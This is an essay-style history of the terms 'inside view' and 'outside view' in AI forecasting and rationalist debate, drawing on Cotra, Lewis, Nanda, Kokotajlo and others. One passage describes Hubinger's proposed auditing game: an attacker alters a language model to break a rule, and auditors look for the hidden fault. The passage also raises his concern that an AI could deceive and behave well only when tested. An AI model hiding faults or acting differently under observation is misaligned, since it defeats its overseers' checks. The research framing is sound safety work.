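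In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months. With that rate in place of the 2.5 years in the example above, the gap shrinks by 2.4 doublings a year and closes in about eight years instead of 15. Progress on predicting text may not carry over to everything a transformative AI would have to do, but researchers could at least measure this rate and replace the model's original estimate. They could not measure how much computation a transformative AI would need, because nobody had trained one yet.

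## The inside view as one's own opinion, 2015 to 2026

People disagreed about whether Cotra's forecast was an inside or an outside view because they disagreed about what kind of evidence it used. By then, many people in the same circles also used the terms to say whose judgment a belief rested on. An inside view was what someone had concluded themselves, and an outside view was what they believed because other people did. In this sense, the same forecast could be an inside view when Cotra stated it and an outside view when a reader repeated it on trust.

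### Explaining a person from the inside

In 2015 Scott Alexander, a blogger training as a psychiatrist, used "inside view" in a sense that had little to do with forecasting. In *Chemical Imbalance*, he defended psychiatrists against the charge that they had misled the public by calling depression a chemical imbalance. He thought "chemical imbalance" was a useful way to tell families to stop explaining a patient's behaviour in the usual way. For example, a father whose son won't get out of bed may conclude that the son is lazy or doesn't love his parents.

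We normally explain what people do by their feelings and reasons. If a man goes to a diner, we say he was hungry. Signals in his brain also explain it, but we don't need to mention them. If he has a seizure, though, there is no point in asking why he chose to move his limbs. Alexander thought depression was enough like a seizure for ordinary explanations to mislead. He also believed biology explains a good deal about political opinions and crime, so he would have found it strange if depression were the one area where people could always trust the inside view.

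The EA Forum gives this remark as an example of the contrast between first-person and third-person perspectives, but it fits only loosely. In Alexander's essay, the person taking the inside view is often the father, who tries to imagine himself in his son's place. Alexander argues against doing this, partly by citing what patients say about their own experience. One reader with bipolar disorder commented that the moods it brings often have no identifiable cause and feel like the effect of a drug.

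Alexander's usage also reverses the one that was becoming common on LessWrong. Muehlhauser would have called an account of how brain chemicals interact an inside view, because it is a causal model, but Alexander presents it as the alternative to the inside view. He used the phrase only once and in passing, so the essay is weak evidence of an established meaning. In both his essay and the later usage, the inside view is how things seem to someone who relies on their own intuitions.

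### A name for what one would think alone

The idea of separating one's own opinion from other people's was older, but it went by other names. In April 2008, two months before Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about growth, Rolf Nelson, a commenter on Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thinks before considering what others think. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) asked readers to suggest one. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" and Hanson suggested "independent belief" or "first impression". The entry does not list "inside view" among the proposals.

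Few people used the distinction until about 2017, when it became popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members were arguing about how far to trust their own judgment when experts disagree with it. Gregory Lewis took the extreme position, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, that a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of anyone else equally good at judging the question.

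In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are looking at a tree. They have the same evidence and are equally good at identifying trees, but Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. A stranger who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and would say 60%. Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he had already used them to reach 80%.

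Averaging helps more as the group grows. If ten people are equally good judges and make independent errors, their average will typically be off by about a third as much as one person's guess, since 1/√10 is about 0.32. But people have to make their own estimates before anyone can average them. Lewis accepted that a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. He therefore distinguished what a person believes "by my lights" from what they believe all things considered. A researcher can argue for an unpopular theory, and keep looking for evidence, while admitting that it is probably wrong.

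*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defined the older term more fully. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you gave no weight to the fact that others disagree. It can reflect their reasons, as far as you know them. Your all-things-considered belief also takes account of what they believe and how much you trust their judgment.

Aird gave an example from his own work on the risk of human extinction and other permanent disasters. His independent impression was that humanity might well be more likely to end up in a dystopia it can never escape than to die out. Few people who had studied these risks seemed to agree with him, so he moved his belief some way towards the more common view and based his career decisions on the adjusted belief. He still sometimes told people his independent impression, and tried to make clear whether he was reporting that or his adjusted belief.

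### Why people should report the two separately

If people report only beliefs that they have adjusted towards those of others, the same opinion gets counted several times. Lewis showed this by adding a third person to the tree example. The effect is clearer with more people. Suppose Adam speaks first and says there is an 80% chance that the tree is an oak. Beatrice and everyone after her privately think the chance is 40%. Each of them hears all the earlier reports, averages them with their own impression, and announces the result.

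| Person | Own impression | What they announce | Average of all impressions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Beatrice | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| Fourth | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Tenth | 40% | 60% | 44% |

Someone who arrives after the tenth person will hear ten people say the tree is probably an oak, although nine of them privately thought it probably wasn't. Adam's opinion makes up half of each later announcement only because he spoke first. If everyone had announced their own impression, the tenth person could have averaged them correctly and reached 44%.

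Separate reports can help even when some people are clearly better judges than others. Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time, and each of the other four is right 75% of the time. If the four copy the best judge, the group is right 90% of the time. If all five vote independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Copying would therefore make each of the four more accurate but the group less accurate. The advantage of voting independently depends on people making different mistakes, and people who learned about AI risk from the same few writers may well make the same ones.

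A reader of Lewis's post found a similar conflict by simulating a crowd that guesses the weight of a cow. Each person's guess was a weighted average of what they saw and the crowd's average so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when the crowd's average counted for about 78% of each guess, but more deference always made the crowd slower to approach the cow's true weight. The reader had not published the simulations and said the results depended on the assumptions.

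*What's this probability you're reporting?* argues that ordinary degrees of belief are well defined, and that there are established ways to bet with them and to combine them with other people's. Unadjusted "inside view" probabilities do not clearly mean anything so definite. After hearing from Beatrice, Adam may still report an inside view of 80%, but he should no longer bet as if that were the chance.

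Adam can still report the 80%, because he formed his opinion before he heard hers. Newcomers to AI risk often learn what well-known researchers believe before they form an opinion. They can't easily subtract that influence, so any exact figure they give for what they would have thought alone is partly a guess. But a rough figure is still useful if it stops a listener from counting one person's opinion ten times because ten people repeat it.

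### What belongs to one's own view

In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk had proposed a stricter rule on LessWrong, under which an individual impression could include only evidence that a person had verified. Hanson liked the proposal but asked where to draw the line, for example whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia, or something another person vaguely remembered looking up long ago, was an impression or a belief. Aird's definition is easier to apply here because it leaves out only the fact that other people hold some belief about the question. Someone forming an independent impression can therefore trust an encyclopedia for the facts.

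A base rate can therefore be part of an inside view in this newer sense. Suppose a researcher uses her model of AI progress to predict human-level AI in 10 years. She then looks up how late past technologies arrived compared with their builders' predictions, and raises her estimate to 20 years. After learning that colleagues she respects expect it in 12 years, she settles on 16. Kahneman and Lovallo would have said that she took an inside view to reach 10 and then corrected it with an outside view. But her independent impression is 20, which includes the base rate. If a colleague asked for her inside view, she could honestly answer either 10 or 20.

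Commenters on Lewis's post noticed this problem in 2017. One thought "inside view" was a bad name for a person's own opinion, because that opinion might rest on a reference class. Another wrote that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute usually distinguished an "inside-view model" from a "belief", and that the belief included corrections for the planning fallacy and took account of other people's opinions. This commenter suggested a third category for a person's estimate after such corrections but before any deference. The researcher's 20 years belongs in that category.

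A hunch can also be an inside view in this sense. If the researcher has no model and simply feels that AI is ten years away, that feeling is still her own unless she picked it up from her friends. Accepting hunches makes sense for avoiding double counting, because listeners need to know only that she didn't copy her opinion from someone else. But they learn nothing about how she reached it, whereas from the term in Kahneman and Lovallo's sense they could at least tell what kind of evidence a forecaster had used.

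### "Form an inside view"

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was told to form an inside view when he was trying to get into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. *How I formed my own views about AI safety* (Nanda, 2022) describes how badly he took this advice. He thought he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help most. Working on something because clever people recommended it seemed low-status to him. The stress almost made him give up on the field.

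Instead Nanda took a year out and did three internships, knowing that he could still go into finance if he didn't like the work. A researcher at OpenAI told him that he too had started without clear views and formed them gradually. At the end of the year Nanda joined the AI company Anthropic, though he was still confused about some questions and deferred to other people on them. One reader, who organised a local effective altruism group, replied that not having inside views had felt low-status to them as well, and made them feel like an impostor. These are personal accounts, so we can't tell from them how many newcomers felt the same pressure.

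The phrase was also familiar enough for an interview podcast about AI to call itself The Inside View. In its episode *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, recorded in 2023, Nanda said that the early arguments for AI safety had made sense to him when he read them, and that he had spent a lot of time with effective altruists. It is hard to tell how much of his early opinion was independent.

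Under Nanda's definition, a person with an inside view has a clear argument that starts from reasonable beliefs about the world and leads to a conclusion such as "working on AI safety is important", and can reach that conclusion without deferring to anyone. He compared this to a gears-level model and said that he did not mean the forecasting sense, in which people usually prefer the outside view. A person can meet only one part of this definition, either by following their own hunch without an argument or by accepting someone else's detailed argument on trust.

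Nanda's slides, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, described a caricature in which people must choose between two extremes. At one extreme, a person has a deep argument from first principles for why AI safety matters, and understands every step and all its implications. At the other, a person thinks AI safety matters because Yudkowsky says so, and sees no need to know more. Nanda called both ridiculous. To forecast the arrival of human-level AI without deferring to anyone, a person would have to understand economics, computer hardware, international relations, finance, politics and deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He doubted anyone was close to being an expert in all of them.

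He therefore treated inside views as a matter of degree. A newcomer can start with the claim that it is worth working to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and break it into smaller claims:

- AI as capable as humans will probably exist within 50 years.
- By default, it will probably want things that lead to catastrophe.
- If it does, it will probably succeed.
- People can do something now to make this less likely.

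The newcomer can then break down each of these. The first might rest on the claim that language models will keep improving as developers use more data and computation. The newcomer may still be trusting other people about whether that trend will last, but now knows which claim they are taking on trust. A reader suggested measuring an inside view by how far a person can break down the question before having to defer to others. The reader warned that beginners often divide the question badly, and that even experienced researchers divide it differently from one another.

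### Reasons to have one anyway

Nanda was not convinced by the obvious reason to form an inside view, which is to have truer beliefs. He thought he could easily find people who were cleverer than he was and had spent longer on a problem. In a second post that year, he suggested taking a majority vote among five respected alignment researchers, or even picking one of the five at random and believing everything that person believes. He predicted that this would give more accurate beliefs than the vast majority of inside views. Inside views feel true, he wrote, but many people's inside views contradict each other, so they can't all be right.

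Nanda had no data to support his prediction, and the result depends on whom one asks. Five alignment researchers will almost certainly agree that alignment is worth working on, since they chose to work on it. Nanda pointed out that most of the world thinks AI safety is nonsense. He also advised people to ask whether experts would find out if their views were wrong. He was happier to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work. By that test, nobody is a very reliable guide to whether AI will cause a catastrophe that has never happened. But newcomers get no better feedback than experts, so this is a reason for everyone to be less confident, not for newcomers to trust themselves over experts.

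Nanda gave more weight to motivation, because he found it hard to work on something he didn't believe in. He also thought that independent opinions helped members of a community notice mistakes and avoid copying one another, but he wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that.

His other main reason was that researchers need a detailed picture of their problem to make the many small choices that come up each day. Suppose ten good researchers each have a different view of how to make AI safe. A newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each a 10% chance of being right. But if she divides her time among ten approaches, she probably won't get far with any. Nanda thought she would do better to pick one researcher and adopt that person's views completely. She would then be working from an inside view that she thinks is probably wrong.

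One reader thought that Nanda's second post should have emphasized this reason much more, since the purpose of an inside view was to make better research possible. An expert who tells a student to work on making neural networks more reliable may have a detailed idea of how AI could go wrong and which solutions might help, but a student who hears only the recommendation doesn't have that idea to work from.

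Much of Nanda's practical advice was about learning how other researchers think. He suggested asking them how their work reduces the risk from AI, repeating the answer in one's own words until they agree that the summary is accurate, and only then deciding whether to believe it. He was more impressed by a newcomer who could explain what five leading researchers believed, and why, than by one who had confident opinions but only a vague idea of theirs. The reader who had emphasized research found it hard to imagine someone who understood another person's view well enough to predict what they would say about new evidence but couldn't judge whether the view was right.

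They also disagreed about how people form inside views. Nanda told newcomers not to shut themselves away and think, because their views would develop as they did research and talked to people. The reader had spent months reading and thinking as a graduate student, which was roughly what Nanda warned against, and believed that it had worked. The reader argued that research on a particular method teaches people about that method, but that nobody can run experiments on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

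Nanda also told newcomers that they didn't need an inside view to do useful work and could rely on someone they trusted. He made his own big decisions largely by deferring to others. A newcomer who follows his advice may learn to explain five researchers' causal models without deciding which, if any, to believe. She could then state five inside views in Muehlhauser and Demski's sense, but she would have none in Aird's sense until she had weighed the arguments herself.

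## The proposal to drop the terms, and their use since, 2021 to 2026

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (June 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked people to stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Two years earlier, he had summarised the research behind *Superforecasting* and urged others to use the outside view far more often. By 2021 he thought the concept was doing more harm than good, because people now applied the term to many methods that had little to do with that research.

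Kokotajlo began with a remark about an AI takeoff, in which AI would go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Someone had said that because nobody has ever seen a takeoff, anyone who wants to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if people had already watched many takeoffs. One reader defended the remark, arguing that without past takeoffs we have poor reference classes but even poorer models. Kokotajlo replied that models often work in completely new situations, such as the first moon landing. Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2008, and had Plato answer that the engineers already had a good record.

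### Two lists

Kokotajlo listed what people seemed to mean by each term, based on his memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. He included his own usage.

| What the person was doing | Example | Name people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counting how often similar events happened in similar situations | Outside view |
| Extending a trend | Using the growth of the world economy to forecast when AI will arrive | Outside view |
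| Combining several methods ("foxy aggregation") | Averaging the results, with intuition setting the weights | Outside view |
| Correcting for bias | Adding years to a forecast because the community attracts people who expect AI soon | Outside view |
| Deferring to many people | Adopting the result of an expert survey | Outside view |
| Distrusting strange ideas (the "anti-weirdness heuristic") | Doubting arguments about AI because they sound like science fiction | Outside view |
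| Citing a prior | Calling an event unlikely because it seems like a rare sort of event | Outside view |
| Using a gears-level model | Arguing from how language models learn that more data and computation could produce human-level AI | Inside view |
| Using any model at all | Treating AI progress as a function of computation and time | Inside view |
| Deferring to a few people | Adopting the opinion of the people one trusts most | Inside view |
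| Imagining something in detail | Picturing current AI with a trillion times more computation and judging what it could do | Inside view |
| Extending a trend and defending the choice | Arguing that computation drives AI progress, then extending the trend in computation | Inside view |
| Drawing on expertise | A neuroscientist's estimate of when researchers will be able to copy the brain's main principles | Inside view |
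| Cotra's forecast | Her estimate of when developers can afford to train a transformative AI | Both |

Some of these uses contradict the original distinction. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base-rate data from priors in 1977, but people later called even intuitive priors outside views. The anti-weirdness heuristic might count as a reference class forecast if the people using it had checked how often strange-sounding claims turn out to be true, but those Kokotajlo had in mind had not checked this.

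The strangest entry on the inside-view list is deference to a few people. By these lists, believing what 500 researchers said in a survey is taking an outside view, while believing what three friends say is taking an inside view, though neither involves looking at the details of the case. In Nanda's sense, adopting the friends' opinion would be the opposite of an inside view.

To explain why Cotra's model was on both lists, Kokotajlo suggested that the terms might be relative. Her model looks like an inside view compared with a forecast that only extends economic growth, and like an outside view compared with simply believing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A reader on LessWrong developed a similar idea. Someone who brings up Moore's law in a discussion of how a computer chip works is taking the outside view. If the discussion is already about long-run trends, the outside view is to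 ask how likely it is that we live at such an unusual moment in history. This explains the double listing well, but it also means that a listener learns very little from the term without knowing what the speaker is comparing the argument with.

Kokotajlo accepted that each list might have some underlying pattern. But he thought that if he shuffled the items into new pairs of lists, he could find patterns at least as good in those.

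### What Kokotajlo objected to

When people told Kokotajlo that something was unlikely "on the outside view", he often had to ask how they had reached that conclusion. Sometimes they had a reference class and data, as the researcher Tom Davidson did when he used four reference classes to forecast transformative AI. Sometimes they only meant that the idea sounded strange. A reader on the EA Forum rarely had this trouble, because the people he talked to usually said which trend or experts they were relying on, and he didn't mind asking when they left it out.

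Nobody had counted how often either happened. Kokotajlo wrote that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved reference classes, but he introduced the figure with "I feel like". It is his impression of his own conversations, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem was among other people.

He also objected to a popular forecasting method in which the forecaster makes some outside-view estimates, adds inside-view estimates if she considers herself an expert, and averages them using whatever weights feel right. The method has no rule for choosing the weights, but they affect the result. If her outside-view estimate of an event's probability is 10% and her inside-view estimate is 50%, she will forecast 30% with equal weights, but 18% if she gives the outside view four times as much weight.

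People credited this recipe to Tetlock, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had used it until recently. In Kokotajlo's summary of Tetlock's advice, a forecaster breaks the question into parts where that helps, looks for a reference class for each part, adjusts cautiously for other evidence, then looks at the question from other perspectives and combines the results. One reader thought this was much the same as the recipe, since Tetlock tells people to start with the outside view and adjust it using the inside view. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock gives this advice to everyone, whereas the recipe lets only experts adjust, even though Tetlock had found that experts' own judgments were often poor.

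Another reader had used almost exactly this recipe a few months earlier to form his view on AI timelines, and defended it as a reasonable shortcut. Kokotajlo agreed that it was probably better than intuition alone, because it makes people consider more arguments before they settle on a number. But he saw almost no evidence that sorting methods into "inside" and "outside" worked better than sorting them in any other way. This challenge was fair, because the Good Judgment Project had tested training that included comparison classes, but not whether forecasters do better if they divide all their methods into these two groups.

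Kokotajlo's last complaint was that people gave other methods the credit that reference class forecasting had earned. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2035 but worries that her friends are too excited about it, so she says that on the outside view it will arrive in 2045. She may be right to correct for their excitement, but she chose the ten years by intuition, and she may have overlooked a bias in the other direction, such as a reluctance to believe anything so dramatic. By contrast, a builder who looks up his last twenty renovations learns how late they usually finished. Kokotajlo thought correcting for bias by intuition could be valid, but he didn't want people to call it the outside view.

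### Words to use instead

Rationalists "taboo" a word by carrying on a discussion without it, so that everyone has to say what they mean. Kokotajlo wanted people to do this permanently with both terms. He still thought every method on his lists was appropriate in some situations, even the anti-weirdness heuristic, and he said he loved reference classes.

He suggested fourteen replacements. Nine name a way of reaching a conclusion: reference class forecasting, analogy, trend extrapolation, foxy aggregation, bias correction, deference, the anti-weirdness heuristic, priors, and models. The other five are "independent impression", "it seems to me that", "subject matter expertise", "intuition" and "wild guess". Someone who says "On the outside view, AI probably won't cause a catastrophe" might mean any of these three things, illustrated with invented details.

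| Replacement term | What the speaker could say | What a listener could then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | "I found 40 earlier warnings that a technology would cause a global catastrophe. None came true, so I put the chance at about 2%." | How did you choose the 40, and were those technologies much like AI? |
| Deference | "Most economists I follow think it's unlikely, and I'm taking their word for it." | Have they studied the question, or are they repeating one another? |
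| Anti-weirdness heuristic | "It sounds like science fiction, and I distrust claims that sound like that." | How often have claims like that been right? |

The 2% comes from Laplace's rule, which gives 1 in 42 after 40 failures. All three speakers reach the same conclusion, but a listener would need different evidence to change each one's mind.

Two of the replacements also help separate a person's own opinion from an opinion based on the details of a case. In the copy published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, an "independent impression" is an opinion formed without deferring to others, as it is for Aird. "It seems to me that" also leaves out any correction for your own biases. The researcher who moved from 10 years to 20 because of a base rate, and then to 16 because of her colleagues, can now say, "It seems to me that AI is 10 years away, my independent impression is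 20 years, and all things considered I believe 16."

The new terms can become vague too. Kokotajlo noticed that people sometimes say "my model is" when they only mean "I think", and a friend who read his draft warned him that "on priors" had the same problem as "on the outside view".

### Objections from readers

Yudkowsky worried that people who followed the advice would call everything "reference class forecasting". They could still choose a class that gave the answer they wanted and claim to be following Tetlock. He proposed the rule that a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Kokotajlo agreed and added "analogy" to his list. He hoped that the words "reference class" would at least prompt people to ask which class the forecaster had used and why it was the best one.

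The rule excludes some bad comparisons but allows others, because a forecaster can satisfy it by choosing a class whose members are very unlike one another. Hanson's four growth eras included animal brains and the industrial economy, which have so little in common that AI may well differ from them no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky also wanted the new case to come from "the same bag" as the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping does. Another reader answered that even the shopping example requires judgment, because this year might differ from the last ten in some way that matters, though that judgment is much easier than one about AI.

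The EA Forum reader who had rarely found the terms confusing wanted to keep them, and gave an example of an outside view that he thought people had neglected. A few years earlier, some people had argued that AI systems had become about as intelligent as insects just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI might follow when computers matched a human brain. He pointed out that Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Nick Bostrom had all made similar comparisons decades earlier. Since clever people had repeatedly compared very different AI systems to insects, he suggested that the comparison might be too easy to make.

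Another reader looked up Bostrom's remark and thought it was probably a joking way of saying that the AI of the 1970s was stupid. The first reader conceded that this might be right. He still thought the older cases were a reason for suspicion, but a weaker one if researchers were now comparing AI with insects more carefully. The exchange supports part of Kokotajlo's case, because people could check the outside view only after its defender had named the cases in the reference class.

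Alex Altair posted the most critical response, a review under the article. He thought many of the uses on the lists were valid, and suspected that Kokotajlo had heard some of them only once. He pointed out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but that those words are still worth keeping. He found his own broad distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful, and saw nothing wrong with terms departing from their original meanings.

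Altair objected most to the word "permanently". He argued that people taboo a word to remember why they needed the concept, not to ban it. He would have advised people to think about what they mean before saying "outside view", and to ask what others mean when they say it. He recalled that conversations had generally not improved when someone brought up the slogan "taboo the outside view". Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by his own, because other people had told him that the slogan helped. He suggested that polling the community would be the best way to find out whether it did.

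Altair's version would deal with the first complaint if people ask. It would do less about borrowed credit, since a listener who thinks "outside view" means a scientifically proven method may see no reason to ask.

Another commenter agreed that calling Hanson's series of growth jumps an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was, but kept using both terms. The commenter described the methods on the outside list as ways to look for patterns, and those on the inside list as ways to look for mechanisms. For example, noting that new technologies usually arrive late relies on a pattern, while explaining why a particular one will be late relies on a mechanism. The commenter didn't think either kind was better, or that scientists had endorsed one over the other.

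This is the best case for keeping the terms, and it has some support from Kahneman. A LessWrong reader pointed out that *Noise*, which Kahneman later wrote with others, sometimes uses "statistical thinking" and "causal thinking" in place of outside and inside views. But the contrast doesn't fit everything on the lists. Believing three trusted friends involves no mechanism, and a forecaster who averages several methods may be combining patterns and mechanisms. People who mean this contrast could also say "pattern" and "mechanism" instead.

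### "My real reason"

Two months after publishing the article, Kokotajlo found a use he had missed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had proposed a game to test how well people can find hidden faults in a language model. An attacker alters the model so that it breaks some stated rule, and an auditor, who sees only the altered model, has to find and describe the fault. Hubinger wanted researchers to play this game and eventually train an AI to take over as auditor.

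Hubinger wrote that his "real reason" for wanting the project was his inside view. He feared that advanced AI would learn to deceive people and would then be able to hide it, so developers would have to prevent deception during training. An AI can behave well whenever someone is testing it, so they would need to examine how it works inside as well as what it does. He hoped that work on automated auditing would teach researchers how to do that. He added that readers could reject this argument and still like the project, and he gave more general reasons for it, such as the need for better tools to understand AI systems.

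Kokotajlo commented that this use of "inside view" was common in their community but had little to do with the original meaning, and suggested that Hubinger say "real reason" instead. Hubinger replied that he had thought "inside view" originally meant any method other than reference class forecasting. He also denied that the two phrases meant the same thing, saying that his inside view happened to be his real reason in this case.

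Kokotajlo answered that nobody could use the planning experiments to show that Hubinger's own argument was less trustworthy than the general reasons he had listed after it. He wondered whether "inside view" was supposed to mean something more, perhaps that the argument was controversial and Hubinger did not expect everyone to accept it. If so, he hadn't understood that from the phrase. By then he regretted raising the matter, and conceded that it was fair enough if enough people still wanted the terms after reading his article.

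Hubinger usefully separated his reasons, so readers could see which ones depended on his fears about deception. But he defined "inside view" very broadly, as everything except reference class forecasting, so the term covers his chain of argument, a hunch and a friend's opinion.

### How writers used the terms in 2025 and 2026

The original meaning survived in some places. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, defines the outside view by reference classes, much as Kahneman and Lovallo did. It then argues that AI has made many of the old classes useless for planning a career. For example, most new programming languages attract few users, but their designers had to work without AI. According to the post, someone who designs one now has something like a team of tireless engineers and should aim higher.

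The writer claimed only that successful projects could achieve far more, not that fewer projects would fail. If one project in ten succeeds, raising the value of a success from 10 units to 100 raises the average value of a project from 1 unit to 10, even though nine in ten still fail. The argument therefore depends on how much more people can do with AI, and the writer had no record of projects to show this. A young mathematician replied that AI tools made him at most 1.25 times as productive, and asked for examples of people who had become five times as productive. So the writer kept the original meaning but replaced the old reference class with one whose results nobody had recorded yet.

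Kokotajlo followed his own advice that December. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which he helped to write, forecasts when AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI company and how quickly it might then become superintelligent. It starts from a trend in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, then allows for the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Kokotajlo called the model "gearsy" and said some people might call it "inside-viewy", but that he disliked that term.

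The model gave a later date for fully automated coding than his intuition did. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and moved most of the way towards the model's date, though he still found it hard to believe that full automation was more than five years off, given how much had happened in the previous five. The old term would have hidden the difference between the model and his intuition, because by his 2021 lists, people would have called both an inside view. His colleague Eli Lifland also separated the model's forecast from his overall view. With his settings, the model's median date was late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and AI developers might run short of data.

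Writers were still linking to Kokotajlo's article in 2026. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, linked to it in January in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, his reply to a blogger's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A post in June also linked to it and attacked another popular term, "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

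The host of Doom Debates, an interview show, defended p(doom) much as Altair had defended "outside view". He agreed that if everyone put p(doom) between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether it was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either gave a figure far outside that range, such as 0.1%, or disputed the idea of giving one at all. He could tell from their answers that they disagreed with him, but he had to ask further questions to find out why.

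Other researchers still used "inside view" without defining it. In a post at the top of *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in August 2026, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo wrote, "My inside view is that the principles of agency are scale-free". He seems to have meant that the same principles govern goal-directed behaviour at every size, from a single mind to a whole society, because he concluded that evidence from economics and politics could help with technical work on alignment. This is a general theory that he believes, not a forecast about a particular case.

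In the same post Ngo quoted a message explaining why he thought his public writing on controversial political subjects helped his work on AI. One paragraph is labelled "Inside view" and another "Outside view". In the first, he argued that the future of AI is closely tied to problems in modern institutions, and that colonialism is probably the best example of how a more capable group might take power from a less capable one. In the second, he argued that intellectual taboos had done more harm than most people expected. He drew lessons from history in both paragraphs and gave no base rate in either. The comparison with colonialism could easily have gone under "Outside view", since it uses past cases as a guide to a new one. Perhaps he meant to separate reasons that depend on his own picture of AI from reasons that someone without that picture could accept, as Hubinger had done five years earlier.

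In October 2026, LessWrong's reference page still defined both terms in the forecasting sense, with links to Kokotajlo's proposal to drop them and to Demski's proposal to replace them.

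## What evidence supports each thing now called an inside view

A researcher who says her inside view is that human-level AI is five years away could mean at least five things. She may have a causal model of AI progress, an argument from general premises, or a trend she has reason to expect will continue. Or she may mean only that she didn't take the figure from anyone else, or that five years feels right. Kokotajlo complained that people gave other methods credit that belonged to reference class forecasting. In the same way, people can blame all five for the errors found in the planning studies, which tested none of them in the form that AI researchers use.

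Anyone who uses Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 formula has to put a number on how much to trust the personal estimate.

### One estimate, several forecasts

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose comparable technologies took an average of 40 years to arrive from a similar stage, and the researcher's own estimate for AI is 5 years. If the correlation ρ between forecasts like hers and outcomes is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 40 + 0.6 × (5 − 40) = 19 years. If ρ is 0.1, it is 36.5 years.

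A critic could also accept her ρ but object to the class of technologies.

| Average for the chosen class | Forecast if ρ = 0.1 | Forecast if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 18.5 years | 11 years |
| 40 years | 36.5 years | 19 years |
| 80 years | 72.5 years | 35 years |

Everyone in this example agrees that her own estimate is 5 years, but the forecasts run from 11 to 72.5 years because people disagree about how well such estimates predict outcomes and which technologies resemble AI. Changing the class average from 40 years to 20 lowers the forecast by 8 years if ρ is 0.6, but by 18 years if ρ is 0.1. A sceptic who gives her estimate almost no weight therefore depends heavily on his own judgment about which class to use.

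Nobody can calculate ρ from a single event, so the researcher needs a record on other questions. A tester could use one of the methods that Kahneman and Tversky suggested, giving her pairs of AI milestones and asking which will come first. If she is right 80% of the time, her ρ is roughly 0.6, and if she is right 55% of the time, it is roughly 0.1. Even 20 pairs would help to tell these apart, since someone who is right 55% of the time would have only about a 2% chance of getting 16 or more correct.

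That calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but AI milestones often aren't, because one improvement in language models can bring several of them forward together. Skill at ordering milestones a year or two away may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Still, her score would give a listener some evidence about ρ. The other evidence he could get depends on what she means by "inside view".

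| What she means | What an outsider can check | What record would show it is reliable | Do the planning studies count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal model | Each part, and how the parts combine | Forecasts of the parts, and of what happens when one changes | Partly, since a model can leave out the same delays as a plan |
| A first-principles argument | Whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows | Earlier predictions from the same premises | Not directly, though long chains of steps invite a similar error |
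| A trend with a reason behind it | The data, and whether the supposed cause still operates | How long trends with similar causes have lasted | Yes, if it is the pace of her own project; otherwise hardly |
| An independent impression | Whether she deferred to anyone | Her own past forecasts | Nobody can tell until she says what it rests on |
| A hunch | Very little, apart from her experience | Her scored hunches on similar questions | Yes, if she is picturing her own plan going well; otherwise hardly |

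### Models, arguments and trends

Cotra's biological anchors model has an unusually full record because she published its parts, which let others compare them with what happened. In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card that John Crox had drawn up a year earlier from Epoch AI's data. One part of the model was effective computation, which is the computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

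If an AI needed a trillion times more effective computation than developers had, they would take about 22 years to reach that amount at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. They were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed to match an older system halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, such as the one in that study, than on hard ones.

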